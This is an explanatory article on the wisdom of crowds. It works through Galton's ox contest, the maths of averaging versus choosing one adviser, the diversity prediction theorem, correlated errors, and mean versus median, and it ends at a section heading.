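# The wisdom of crowds: combining opinions versus choosing among advisers

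## Two ways to use several opinions

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of a combined opinion, such as the average of many people's estimates, to be closer to the truth than most of the individual opinions. This matters when people must act on a number before its true value is known, as in an example from *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012). On January 3, 2006, the chief financial officer of a small American manufacturer reads roughly 50 economists' six-month forecasts of several economic indicators in her newspaper. She also reads that one of them, Sung Won Sohn, was the most accurate over the previous six months. Her company's investments depend on how she interprets the forecasts. She can use only Sohn's, or she can combine all of them by a fixed rule.

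Both approaches have a long history. Plato has Socrates argue that good decisions rest on knowledge and not on numbers, so if one person present understands the matter, the others should take his advice and ignore everyone else's. The best-known evidence for combining opinions dates from 1907, when the statistician Francis Galton published the results of a weight-guessing contest at a cattle show. Forecasters took up the idea in earnest after J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published an influential article on combining forecasts in 1969, and James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) brought it to general readers.

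In this field a *judge* is anyone, or any computer model, that gives an estimate, a vote or a probability. An *adviser* is a judge whose opinion a decision maker may use. *Averaging* means taking the mean of all the estimates with equal weights, so each of 50 forecasts counts for one fiftieth. *Choosing* means adopting one judge's opinion and ignoring the rest. Mannes and colleagues point out that choosing is also a way of weighting, with a weight of one on a single forecast and zero on all the others. The finance chief can average without any view about which economists are good, but she needs such a view to choose, and it has to be right often enough.

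Averaging needs numbers, so yes-or-no questions call for a *majority vote* instead, which takes the answer that more than half of the judges give. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on hybrid human and AI decisions, lists two conditions for it to work well: the individuals must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. Another option is the *median*, the middle estimate when all are sorted by size. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, note that the median requires only an ordering, so a panel can use it on exam grades such as A, B and C, for which a mean makes no sense. The median also resists absurd entries. If a few people in Galton's contest had written zero or a million pounds, the mean would have changed but the median would have barely moved.

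### Galton's ox

The contest took place in 1906 at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence for a card on which to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the closest guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed about 800 cards, discarded 13 as defective or illegible, and ranked the remaining 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198, an error of 0.8 percent. He preferred the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

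A reader, R. H. Hooker, then wrote to *Nature* that the mean looked closer still, and Galton replied that the mean of all the cards was 1,197 pounds. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's working papers and found that he had made small copying errors. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, exactly the mean, and the correct median was 1,208 pounds, which was 11 pounds too high.

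A result that accurate is partly luck, and one contest can't show how often to expect it. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, suspect that people retell the successes and forget the failures. They cite three other guessing experiments, in which the mean missed the number of candies in a jar by 16.5 percent, the length of a paper strip by 1.8 percent and the number of pages in a book by 28.4 percent. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most of the entrants in Galton's contest were probably butchers, farmers and others who estimated the weight of cattle for a living, judging by similar competitions in Cornwall.

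Averaging did much worse in a much larger contest. In the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the Dutch chain Holland Casino asked visitors how many small objects were in a transparent container, with €100,000 for the closest answer. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analyzed the entries, almost 1.2 million in all. A minority of enormous guesses made the mean 346 to 911 percent too high, depending on the year, and it was more accurate than only 10 to 14 percent of the entries. But in each year, at least one player guessed the exact number.

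### Which error, and compared with whom

The *absolute error* of an estimate is its distance from the truth, in either direction. The *squared error* is that distance multiplied by itself, so one miss of 20 pounds counts as much as four misses of 10. In Galton's data, the typical error looks rather different under the two measures. Half of the entries lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, so at least half of the entrants missed by less than 40. But Karl Pearson, Galton's biographer, calculated a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds around the mean. Since the mean equaled the true weight, that figure is also the square root of the entrants' average squared error. It is so far above 40 because of the wild guesses.

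It matters even more whose error we compare with the crowd's. Suppose five judges forecast a firm's sales, in thousands of units, and sales turn out to be 100.

| | Estimate | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 78 | 22 | 484 |
| Judge B | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge C | 108 | 8 | 64 |
| Judge D | 112 | 12 | 144 |
| Judge E | 128 | 28 | 784 |
| Mean of the five errors | | 14.2 | 295.4 |
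| Average of the five estimates | 105 | 5 | 25 |

Picking one of these judges at random gives an expected absolute error of 14.2. This mean of the individual errors is called the *average judge*. The average of the five estimates misses by only 5. An average of estimates can never do worse than the average judge on either measure of error, as the short proof below shows. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, found that people commonly think averaging two estimates gains nothing over the average judge, but the gain can be large. When Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, drew estimates of the calories in various foods from a pool, single estimates missed by 91 calories on average and averages of six missed by 55.

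The average of the five sales forecasts also comes closer to the truth than *most of the judges*, but this is not guaranteed. If E had said 228 instead of 128, the average would have been 125. It would still have beaten the average judge, whose error would have grown to 34.2, but A, B, C and D would all have been closer to the truth. The median is safer by this standard because it always does at least as well as half of the judges. If the truth lies above the median, everyone below the median is further off than the median is, and if the truth lies below it, everyone above the median is further off.

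The *best member* is the most accurate judge in the group, and knowing who that is helps only if the decision maker finds out before making the forecast. Once the sales figure is in, B turns out to be the best member, with an error of 1, and beats the average, but nobody could have used that fact to make the forecast. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, reports a classroom exercise in which Jack Soll asks how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a large water bottle. The answer is $69, the guesses average $70, and a student picked at random misses by $45. Someone in the room may have guessed $69, but Soll remarks that it is difficult to know in advance who.

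Before the event, the firm has to go by something else, usually past results. If these had led it to choose D, its error would have been 12, and averaging would have been better. If B had a long record far ahead of everyone else's, the firm could have known to choose B, which would have been better than averaging. The finance chief with her newspaper faces this comparison, and either method can be better. Settling it takes many questions, because the judge who is most accurate in the long run can still do badly on any one question.

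Siqueira Neto and Fontanari's data show that how good a crowd looks depends on what it is compared with. They analyzed 15,455 forecasting contests from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's long-running survey of professional economists. The mean forecast was more accurate than most of the economists in 67 percent of the contests. It was more accurate than all of them in 1.5 percent, and the median was in 2.6 percent. The crowd's average error was about 20 percent, compared with about 22 percent for an economist picked at random and 15 percent for the winners of the individual contests. No rule for using forecasts could have matched the winners' 15 percent.

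Writers on the subject slide from one comparison to another. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that some take crowd wisdom to mean beating the "average member" and others take it to mean beating even the best members. According to the abstract of *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, the average usually beats most individuals and often beats the person whom the group perceives as most knowledgeable. That person is a best member guessed beforehand. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) goes further and wrongly claims that the average in Galton's contest is consistently better than any individual's best guess. Galton's worksheets, which Wallis reproduces, show that one entrant wrote exactly 1,197 pounds and so tied with the mean. Galton's own table of percentiles implies that about a tenth of the entrants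 came closer than the median.

Whether a crowd counts as wise can depend on what it is compared with. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if its combined estimate has a lower expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member. They re-examined a sports betting experiment in which Joseph Simmons and colleagues had varied the betting information to bias people's predictions. Simmons and colleagues had taken their results as evidence against the wisdom of crowds. Davis-Stober and colleagues agreed that the crowd was not particularly accurate, but found that it had still done better than its members overall. A crowd that is wise in their sense may still be too inaccurate for someone who needs a good estimate.

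### Random error, personal bias and shared bias

How much a crowd gains from averaging depends on where its errors come from. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel treat an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias, meaning a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. Van Dolder and van den Assem divide the bias again, into a part that belongs to one person and a part that the whole population has in common. They write the error of person $i$ on that person's $j$-th attempt as

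$$x_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_{ij}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the random error, $u_i$ is the person's own bias, and $\mu$ is the *shared bias*. A butcher who guesses 1,190 pounds on one day and 1,210 on the next, with no new information, shows random error. If his guesses run 30 pounds high year after year because he is used to a heavier breed, that is his own bias. If the ox has an unusually thick hide that nobody at the show can see, everyone's guess will tend to be too high, which is shared bias.

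Averaging many guesses by one person reduces only the random error. Averaging across people also reduces the error from personal biases, since one person's habit of guessing high offsets another's habit of guessing low. It does not reduce a bias that everyone shares, however many people take part.

If all five judges had missed the same piece of bad news and each sales forecast were 30 higher, the average would rise to 135 and miss by 35. The average judge would also miss by 35, because every forecast would be too high and no errors would offset each other, so averaging would gain nothing on absolute error. It would still do better on squared error, 1,225 against an average of about 1,495 for the individual judges, because squaring penalizes the scatter among them. Judge A, whose original forecast of 78 was among the worst, would have the best of the five at 108.

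Because many of the casino's players entered more than once, van Dolder and van den Assem could estimate how much of the error came from players' own biases and how much was random. They used logarithms, which suit guesses that are wrong by multiples more than by fixed amounts. Differences between players' biases had about twice the variance of the random error, so one person gains little by guessing repeatedly. With the effects of learning removed, even an unlimited number of guesses by one player would be worth only about as much as single guesses from one and a half players. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, reach a compatible result for forecasters. They find that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise and does little to reduce bias.

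The casino entries also give a rough measure of the shared bias. The geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting the result back to an ordinary number, is much less affected by a few enormous guesses than the ordinary mean. It was 19 percent too low in 2013, 32 percent too low in 2014, and 86 percent too high in 2015. With several hundred thousand entries a year, the random errors and the players' own biases must have nearly canceled out, so the remaining error is close to the shared bias. The bias changed direction between 2014 and 2015, so a correction based on the first two years would have made the 2015 estimate worse.

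## The arithmetic of averaging estimates

Averaging two estimates is more accurate, on average, than picking one at random when the truth lies between them. Suppose the true value is 100 and two judges say 90 and 120. Their errors are 10 and 20, so a random pick misses by 15 on average. The average of the estimates is 105, which misses by only 5. If the judges say 110 and 120 instead, their errors are still 10 and 20, and a random pick still misses by 15 on average. But the average of the estimates is now 115, which also misses by 15, so averaging doesn't help.

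Larrick and Soll introduced the term *bracketing* in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. Two estimates bracket the truth when they fall on opposite sides of it. If one judge is a distance $a$ too low and the other a distance $c$ too high, the average judge's error is $(a+c)/2$ and the error of the average is $|a-c|/2$. The second error is lower by the smaller of $a$ and $c$, which is 10 for the estimates of 90 and 120. Averaging therefore helps most when both judges miss widely in opposite directions, and very little when either judge is nearly right.

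With estimates of 90 and 120, the average also beats the better of the two judges. Herzog and Hertwig show in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* that if two estimates bracket the truth, their average beats the better one as long as the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If the truth is 100, a judge who says 110 would gain from averaging with any second estimate between 70 and 110.

Real estimates often fail to bracket the truth. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity, and then to answer again. One student's first answer and another student's answer fell on opposite sides of the true date 17.6 percent of the time, about the rate expected from two independent judges who each have a 90 percent chance of erring in the same direction. Two answers from the same student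 bracketed the date 7.9 percent of the time if the student simply tried again, and 13.6 percent if the student first had to assume that the earlier answer was wrong and think of reasons why. Averaging helped more when bracketing was more common. Compared with a student's first answer alone, averaging it with another student's answer improved accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, averaging it with the student's own reconsidered answer by 4.1, and averaging it with a plain second try by 0.3.

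Larrick, Mannes and Soll point out in *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* that judges are more likely to bracket the truth, with estimates on both sides of it, when their errors are independent. If each judge is also as likely to be too high as too low, two judges bracket the truth half the time, and five judges all fall on the same side on only one question in 16. When at least one estimate is on the opposite side from the others, the panel's average has a smaller absolute error than the average judge.

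### When the scoring favors an average

Whether averaging helps also depends on how the decision maker weighs errors. A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each possible error. Absolute error and squared error are both *convex* loss functions, which means that a straight line between any two points on the graph never falls below the graph.

If the loss function is convex, the loss of an averaged estimate is never greater than the judges' average loss. On a plot of loss against estimate, a straight line joining the points for two judges never runs below the curve between them. The line's height at its midpoint is the mean of the two judges' losses, and the curve's height at the same estimate is the loss of their averaged estimate. The same result holds for any number of judges and for unequal weights, and is known as Jensen's inequality.

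The graph of absolute error is a V with its point at the truth. Two estimates on the same side of the truth lie on the same straight arm, so the error of their average equals the average of their errors, and averaging gains nothing. If the estimates bracket the truth, the line between them passes above the V, so their average has a smaller error than the two estimates have on average. The graph of squared error curves everywhere, so averaging produces some gain whenever the estimates differ. If the truth is 100, estimates of 110 and 120 have squared errors of 100 and 400, which average 250, while the squared error of 115 is 225.

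Two probability forecasts can never bracket the truth, because an event either happens or doesn't, which puts the truth at 1 or 0, one end of the scale. If two forecasters put the chance of rain at 60 and 90 percent and it rains, their average of 75 percent has an absolute error of 0.25, exactly the mean of 0.40 and 0.10. On squared error the average does better, 0.0625 against a mean of 0.085. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also convex, so the average forecast never scores worse than the mean of the individual scores. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, rely on this kind of result when they average the forecasts of several language models.

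The guarantee fails for losses that aren't convex. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Error of Crowds* uses the square root of the distance from the truth as the loss and supposes that a class of students have all erred in the same direction. If the truth is 100 and two students say 104 and 136, their losses are 2 and 6, or 4 on average. Their averaged estimate of 120 has a loss of about 4.5, which is worse than the expected loss of a randomly chosen student. This loss grows more slowly as errors get larger, so averaging adds more to the first student's loss than it removes from the second's.

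Scoring that counts only near-exact answers is a more common and more extreme case. A drilling crew that misses a narrow gas pocket by 50 meters is no better off than one that misses by 500. If two geologists give positions of 100 and 140 and the gas is at 100, picking one at random succeeds half the time, while drilling at the average, 120, always fails.

Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, show with real guesses that averaging more estimates can make a close answer less likely. They had 105 students at the University of São Paulo guess the number of candies in a jar that held 636, and the mean guess was 531. They then drew groups of various sizes from these guesses, 10,000 times for each size, and counted how often a group's mean came within 5 percent of the truth. Groups of five had the best chance, 14 percent. A single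 guess had a better chance than the mean of a group of 20 or more. As the groups grew, their means settled close to 531, well outside the 5 percent band, while single guesses varied enough for some to fall inside it.

Averaging over a larger group can help even when only near-exact answers count, provided that the crowd's shared bias is smaller than the error the scoring allows. When 139 students estimated the length of a paper strip, their mean was 22.0 centimeters, within 5 percent of the true length of 22.4. A single estimate had a 30 percent chance of coming that close, and the chance rose steadily with group size.

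Robin Hanson, an economist, replied to Yudkowsky that advocates of averaging should combine the judges' probability distributions instead of their single estimates, and then choose the best action for the loss at hand. This deals with the drilling example, because the pooled distribution puts half the probability at 100, half at 140 and none at 120. But the method requires judges to supply probabilities, and the finance chief's newspaper prints only point forecasts.

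### The diversity prediction theorem

For squared error there is an exact formula for how much averaging gains. Suppose the truth is 100 and three judges say 90, 110 and 130. Their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, and the mean is 366.7. The average estimate is 110, with a squared error of 100. The *variance* of the estimates is their mean squared distance from their own average. The distances here are 20, 0 and 20, so the squares are 400, 0 and 400 and the variance is 266.7. The three numbers fit together exactly:

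$$100 = 366.7 - 266.7$$

The squared error of the crowd's average always equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. To see why, write $T$ for the truth, $x_i$ for the estimate of judge $i$ and $c$ for the average of all $N$ estimates. Each judge's error splits into the judge's distance from the crowd and the crowd's distance from the truth:

$$x_i - T = (x_i - c) + (c - T)$$

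Squaring both sides and averaging over the judges gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - T)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - c)^2 + (c - T)^2 + 2(c-T)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - c)$$

The last term is zero because the distances above an average always cancel the distances below it. Moving the variance to the other side gives the identity.

The political scientist Scott Page popularized this identity as the *diversity prediction theorem*, where diversity means the variance of the estimates. Machine-learning researchers usually call it the ambiguity decomposition and credit it to Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) derives it for weighted averages as well, with the same weights in every term. If the judge who said 90 gets half of the weight and the others get a quarter each, the average is 105. Its squared error is 25, which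 equals the weighted individual error of 300 minus the weighted variance of 275. Choosing one judge gives that judge all the weight, so the variance is zero and the error is no lower than the judge's own.

The identity is a form of a familiar result in statistics, that the expected squared error of a random estimate equals its squared bias plus its variance. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that applying this result to an estimate drawn at random from a fixed set of judges gives the same equation, with the crowd's error as the bias.

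Adding 30 to all five sales forecasts in the earlier example left their variance at 270.4, so averaging still reduced squared error by that amount but no longer reduced absolute error. Averaging can therefore greatly reduce squared error and still produce an estimate that is badly wrong and no closer to the truth than a typical judge's.

The variance of the forecasts doesn't depend on the truth, so the finance chief could calculate it as soon as she reads the forecasts in her newspaper. She would then know exactly how much averaging will reduce her expected squared error compared with picking an economist at random, though not how large the remaining error will be.

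### Why more diversity need not improve a crowd

Although the formula subtracts diversity, more diversity doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate, because changing the estimates also changes the average individual error. In the table, the truth is still 100, but either the lowest or the highest of the three estimates moves 30 further out.

| Estimates | Average | Squared error of the average | Mean squared error of the judges | Variance |
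|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 110, 130 | 110 | 100 | 366.7 | 266.7 |
| 60, 110, 130 | 100 | 0 | 866.7 | 866.7 |
| 90, 110, 160 | 120 | 400 | 1,266.7 | 866.7 |

Both changes raise the variance to 866.7. Moving the low estimate makes the crowd's average exactly right, while moving the high one quadruples its squared error. No one could have predicted which would happen from the increase in diversity alone.

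Romaniega (2023) makes this objection at length in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. In a two-judge example, the variance more than triples and the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold. Romaniega also quotes a University of Michigan lecture in which Page says that for a large collective error, people must be wrong on average and "I need diversity to be small." But the formula requires only that the individual errors be much larger than the diversity, which may itself be large. Page is more careful in the book *The Diversity Bonus*, which warns against picking the most diverse group because its average error must also be high.

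The crowd's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of its judges, so a crowd of sufficiently accurate judges is always accurate. A crowd can still be inaccurate however diverse its judges' estimates are.

Yudkowsky goes further and calls the identity a tautology. It would hold just as well if someone treated a group of experts' body weights in pounds as estimates of the price of oil. He is right, so the identity is not evidence that crowds are well informed. It is still useful for tracking changes in error, for example when the members of a group influence one another. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies it before and after such influence, and finds that the change in average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in variance. Suppose the judges who said 90, 110 and 130 talk to each other and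 move to 112, 115 and 118. Their average squared error drops from 366.7 to 231, but only because their estimates are now closer together. The average of their estimates has moved from 110 to 115, and its squared error has risen from 100 to 225.

Whether diverse crowds are more accurate in practice is an empirical question, and the data don't support the popular reading. Nobre and Fontanari found almost no correlation between the diversity of their candy-jar groups and the groups' errors. Since they drew all the groups from the same 105 guesses, this is weak evidence. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, used about 200 separate surveys of professional economists for each of three forecast horizons, all predicting American gross domestic product. Greater diversity went with *larger* crowd errors, with rank correlations of 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead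 and 0.14 for four. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

One should expect this if some quarters are harder to forecast than others. In a hard quarter each economist misses by more, which spreads the forecasts out and makes their average less reliable. Disagreement among forecasters is mostly a sign of a difficult question. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had the same spread but no bias, the correlations were even stronger, between 0.37 and 0.44.

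People use "diversity" to mean either weakly correlated errors or spread among the estimates. Douven reserves the word for weakly correlated errors. There is a sound argument that low correlation helps, but it depends on a model of where the errors come from.

### Bias, correlation and the number of judges

Suppose every judge has the same bias $b$, so that each one's errors average $b$ over many questions. Each judge's errors vary around $b$ with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The correlation is 0 when one judge's errors give no information about another's, and 1 when all the judges make the same error on every question.

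The average of $N$ judges has the same bias $b$. Its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances between judges, divided by $N^2$. There are $N$ variances of $s^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, so the expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + s^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N} \;=\; b^2 + r s^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{N}$$

Only the last term on the right shrinks as the panel grows. With $b = 4$, $s = 10$ and $r = 0.3$, the terms are:

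| Judges | Bias, $b^2$ | Correlated error, $rs^2$ | Independent error, $(1-r)s^2/N$ | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 30 | 70 | 116 |
| 5 | 16 | 30 | 14 | 60 |
| 50 | 16 | 30 | 1.4 | 47.4 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 30 | 0 | 46 |

Going from one judge to five almost halves the expected error, but going from five to 50 removes only another 12.6, and no number of judges can bring it below 46. If the judges are alike in accuracy and correlation, a panel of $N$ judges achieves $1 - 1/N$ of the possible improvement, whatever the values of $b$, $s$ and $r$. Five judges achieve 80 percent of it and ten achieve 90 percent.

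Economic forecasts show what the three terms mean. If economists are habitually a little too optimistic, that bias is $b$. An oil shock that none of them foresaw makes all their forecasts wrong in the same direction that year, and a different surprise may have the opposite effect the next year. These errors average out over many years but not across economists in any one year, so they belong to $rs^2$. The term that shrinks as more forecasts are averaged comes from each economist's own misreadings of the data. On a single question the decision maker can't tell habitual bias from a common surprise, and averaging removes neither. Over many questions the bias shows up in the record and can be corrected.

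Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the same formula to model hiring panels and review committees. He converts the size of a correlated panel into an effective number of independent judges:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

For the panels in the table, five judges are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones and 50 are equivalent to 3.2, and the number can never exceed $1/r$, or 3.3. Arbuzov's own example is a committee of twelve people with such similar training that their biases have a correlation of 0.9. For correcting those biases, they are equivalent to 1.1 independent judges, but the random noise in their average falls to 0.29 of a single member's. If the committee met again to assess the same candidate, it would give nearly the same score, and that score would be almost as biased as one person's.

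The formula also supports a limited version of the claim that diversity helps. If the accuracy of the individual judges stays fixed and the correlation between them falls, the crowd's error must fall. With $b = 4$, $s = 10$ and five judges, cutting $r$ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the expected squared error from 60 to 44, which is lower than even an unlimited number of judges could achieve at a correlation of 0.3. In this case, the judges' estimates also spread out more as the crowd improves, because the expected variance among them is $(1-r)s^2(N-1)/N$, which rises from 56 to 72.

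If the judges become less accurate and the correlation stays the same, the spread grows and the crowd gets worse. Doubling $s$ to 20 at a correlation of 0.3 raises the expected variance of five estimates from 56 to 224, and the crowd's expected squared error from 60 to 192. Reia and Fontanari's surveys show this pattern. So someone assembling a panel should look for judges who are about as accurate as the current ones but make different mistakes, and a wide range of answers is not evidence of having found them.

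The correlation can be negative, in which case the judges' errors tend to offset each other. If two judges' errors had equal variances and a correlation of −1, averaging would completely cancel the varying part of their errors. Negative correlations are rare in practice because judges usually face the same evidence and the same surprises.

### Judges with different biases

So far every judge has had the same bias. Suppose instead that three judges have biases of +8, −4 and +2. If the truth is 100 and there is no random error, they say 108, 96 and 102. The average is 102, so the panel has a bias of $(8 - 4 + 2)/3 = +2$. The judges miss by 4.7 on average. The panel's squared error is 4, while the mean squared error of the individual judges is 28.

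The biases cancel only because they differ in direction. With biases of +8, +4 and +6, the panel would have a bias of +6, equal to the judges' average absolute error. Biases can cancel even if the judges are not good. Adding a fourth judge with a bias of −6 to the original three brings the panel's bias to zero, even though this judge is worse than two of the other three.

A panel that stays the same from question to question keeps the bias that remains after its members' estimates are averaged. These three judges will still be 2 too high on average next month and next year, and that +2 serves as $b$ in the formula. Adding new people brings the panel's bias closer to the one people in general share, which helps only if that shared bias is small.

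### The mean and the median

The rules so far have used the mean. The median is the main alternative, and it comes with different guarantees.

For any convex loss, the mean's loss is never greater than the judges' average loss, but a few wild estimates can pull the mean away from most of the others. Reia and Fontanari found one survey of 39 economists in which about 85 percent came closer to the true figure than their mean did. Four of the economists had forecast wildly wrong values. This doesn't contradict the diversity prediction theorem, because those four forecasts also raised the average individual error. Reia and Fontanari conclude that the theorem is largely irrelevant to whether one should use the crowd's forecast. That goes too far if large errors are harmful, since picking an economist at random would sometimes have meant using one of those four forecasts. They have a point if the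 aim is only to come closer than another forecaster.

As proved earlier, the median always does at least as well as half of the judges. When Judge E's estimate in the sales example changed from 128 to 228, the median stayed at 108 and missed by 8, while the mean missed by 25. McNees (1992) stresses in *The uses and abuses of 'consensus' forecasts* that such properties are tautological. A median that beats half of the forecasters is therefore no evidence of how much they know.

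The median can miss by more than the average judge does. If the truth is 100 and five judges say 100, 100, 110, 110 and 110, the median misses by 10, while the average judge and the mean each miss by only 6. But the median can miss by at most twice as much as the average judge, because at least half of the judges always miss by at least as much as the median.

Whether the mean or the median is more accurate depends on the shape of the errors. If the errors are independent, unbiased and follow the normal bell curve, the median's variance in a large group is about 57 percent higher than the mean's, so the median of 100 estimates is about as accurate as the mean of 64. The median does better when extreme errors are more common. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the bell curve, the median of a large group has half the variance of the mean. Neither the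 mean nor the median removes a shared bias, because an error that shifts every estimate by 30 also shifts both of them by 30.

Lopsided distributions make the comparison between the mean and the median harder to predict, because the two then converge to different values, however large the crowd. In Nobre and Fontanari's candy jar, the most common guesses were around half of the true number, and a long tail of high guesses pulled the mean up toward it. The median is less affected by such a tail, so it would probably have been further off. A longer tail can pull the mean far above the true value, as it did in the casino contests.

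The mean also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose three judges estimate the side of a square plot at 1, 2 and 6 kilometers. The mean side is 3 kilometers, which implies an area of 9 square kilometers. If the judges had instead reported the corresponding areas of 1, 4 and 36, the mean would have been 13.7. Hanson raises this problem in his reply to Yudkowsky, as another reason to combine probabilities instead of point estimates. The medians are consistent in this example, with a side of 2 kilometers and an area of 4 square kilometers.

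Among professional forecasters, the choice between the mean and the median often makes little difference. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes the median of its economists' forecasts as their consensus because its staff had always assumed that extreme answers could distort the mean. *Battle of the Forecasts* (2021) reports the staff's first formal test of that assumption. They found generally no difference in accuracy between the two measures for unemployment, real gross domestic product and inflation. Some other variables showed a significant difference, but it was often small.

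## When choosing one adviser is the better rule

Averaging never does worse than picking a judge at random on absolute or squared error, so choosing one judge can be better only when the decision maker has some idea who is more accurate. In 2009 Jack Soll and Richard Larrick published a model of how good that idea has to be. They compared averaging two judges' estimates on every question in a series with always using the judge who seems better.

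*Think Twice and Then* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) uses the PAR model, named for probability, accuracy and redundancy, to give three conditions for choosing one judge to be more accurate than combining both judges' estimates. The decision maker must have a substantial probability of picking the better judge. That judge must be clearly better, as measured by the *accuracy ratio*, which is the weaker judge's mean absolute error divided by the stronger's. The two judges' errors must also be largely redundant, so that their estimates seldom fall on opposite sides of the truth.

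Averaging two judges' estimates can be more accurate than always choosing the better judge. With an accuracy ratio of 1.3, this happens once the estimates bracket the truth about 35 percent of the time.

### Two judges with error spreads of 10 and 15

Suppose the finance chief receives two sales forecasts every quarter, in thousands of units. Neither forecaster has a bias. The *spread* of a judge's errors is their standard deviation, and it is 10 for the stronger judge and 15 for the weaker one, so their mean squared errors are 100 and 225. If the error correlation is $r$, the average of the two has a mean squared error of

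$$\frac{100 + 225 + 2r(10)(15)}{4} = 81.25 + 75r$$

If the judges' errors are independent, the average has a mean squared error of 81.25, lower than the stronger judge's 100. The finance chief should average the two estimates even if she knows which judge is stronger, because the weaker judge's errors, though larger, offset the stronger judge's often enough to make the average more accurate.

With a correlation of 0.5, the average has a mean squared error of 118.75, and the stronger judge alone would do better, at 100. But the person choosing has to know which judge is stronger. If she picks the stronger judge with probability $P$, her expected squared error is $100P + 225(1-P)$, which is below 118.75 only if $P$ is above 85 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. Its second column assumes that the errors are normally distributed.

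| Error correlation | Estimates bracket the truth | Mean squared error of averaging | Choosing wins if $P$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67% | 43.75 | never wins |
| 0 | 50% | 81.25 | never wins |
| 0.25 | 42% | 100 | ties at 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 118.75 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 137.5 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 148.75 | 61% |
| 1 | 0% | 156.25 | 55% |

Squared error favors averaging more than absolute error does, because it penalizes the large misses that come from picking the wrong judge more heavily. At a correlation of 0.5, the required probability of picking the better judge is 85 percent under squared error and 82 percent under absolute error. At a correlation of 1, it is 55 percent under squared error and anything above 50 percent under absolute error. Herzog and Hertwig scored their experiment on absolute error partly for this reason.

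In that experiment, 285 students at the University of Basel answered 20 questions with percentages, such as the world's adult literacy rate, and later answered them again. Students who simply answered twice bracketed the truth 14 percent of the time, with an average accuracy ratio of 1.12. For choosing to beat averaging, a typical student would have had to pick the better set of answers with a probability of between 60 and 80 percent. Students who had to find fault with their first answer, as in Herzog and Hertwig's experiment with historical dates, bracketed the truth 21 or 22 percent of the time, with accuracy ratios of about 1.1. At those values, averaging would have beaten choosing even for a student who always knew which set was better. The accuracy ratios probably make choosing look better than it was, because Herzog and Hertwig divided the worse set's error by the better set's after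 seeing the results. Luck alone would put that ratio above 1 even if both sets came from equally good thinking.

The probability in the model is the chance of knowing which adviser is better over the whole series. This is much easier to know than which adviser will be closer on the next question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, found that forecasters' accuracy in one season had a correlation of about 0.7 with their accuracy in the next, but only about 0.13 with the accuracy of their individual forecasts.

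A bias that both judges share adds the same amount to every mean squared error, so it doesn't change the comparison on squared error. On absolute error, it makes bracketing rarer, which favors choosing for any given accuracy ratio. But it also moves the accuracy ratio toward 1, because both judges are wrong mainly for the same reason, so there is less to gain from finding the better one.

### How much better the best judge has to be

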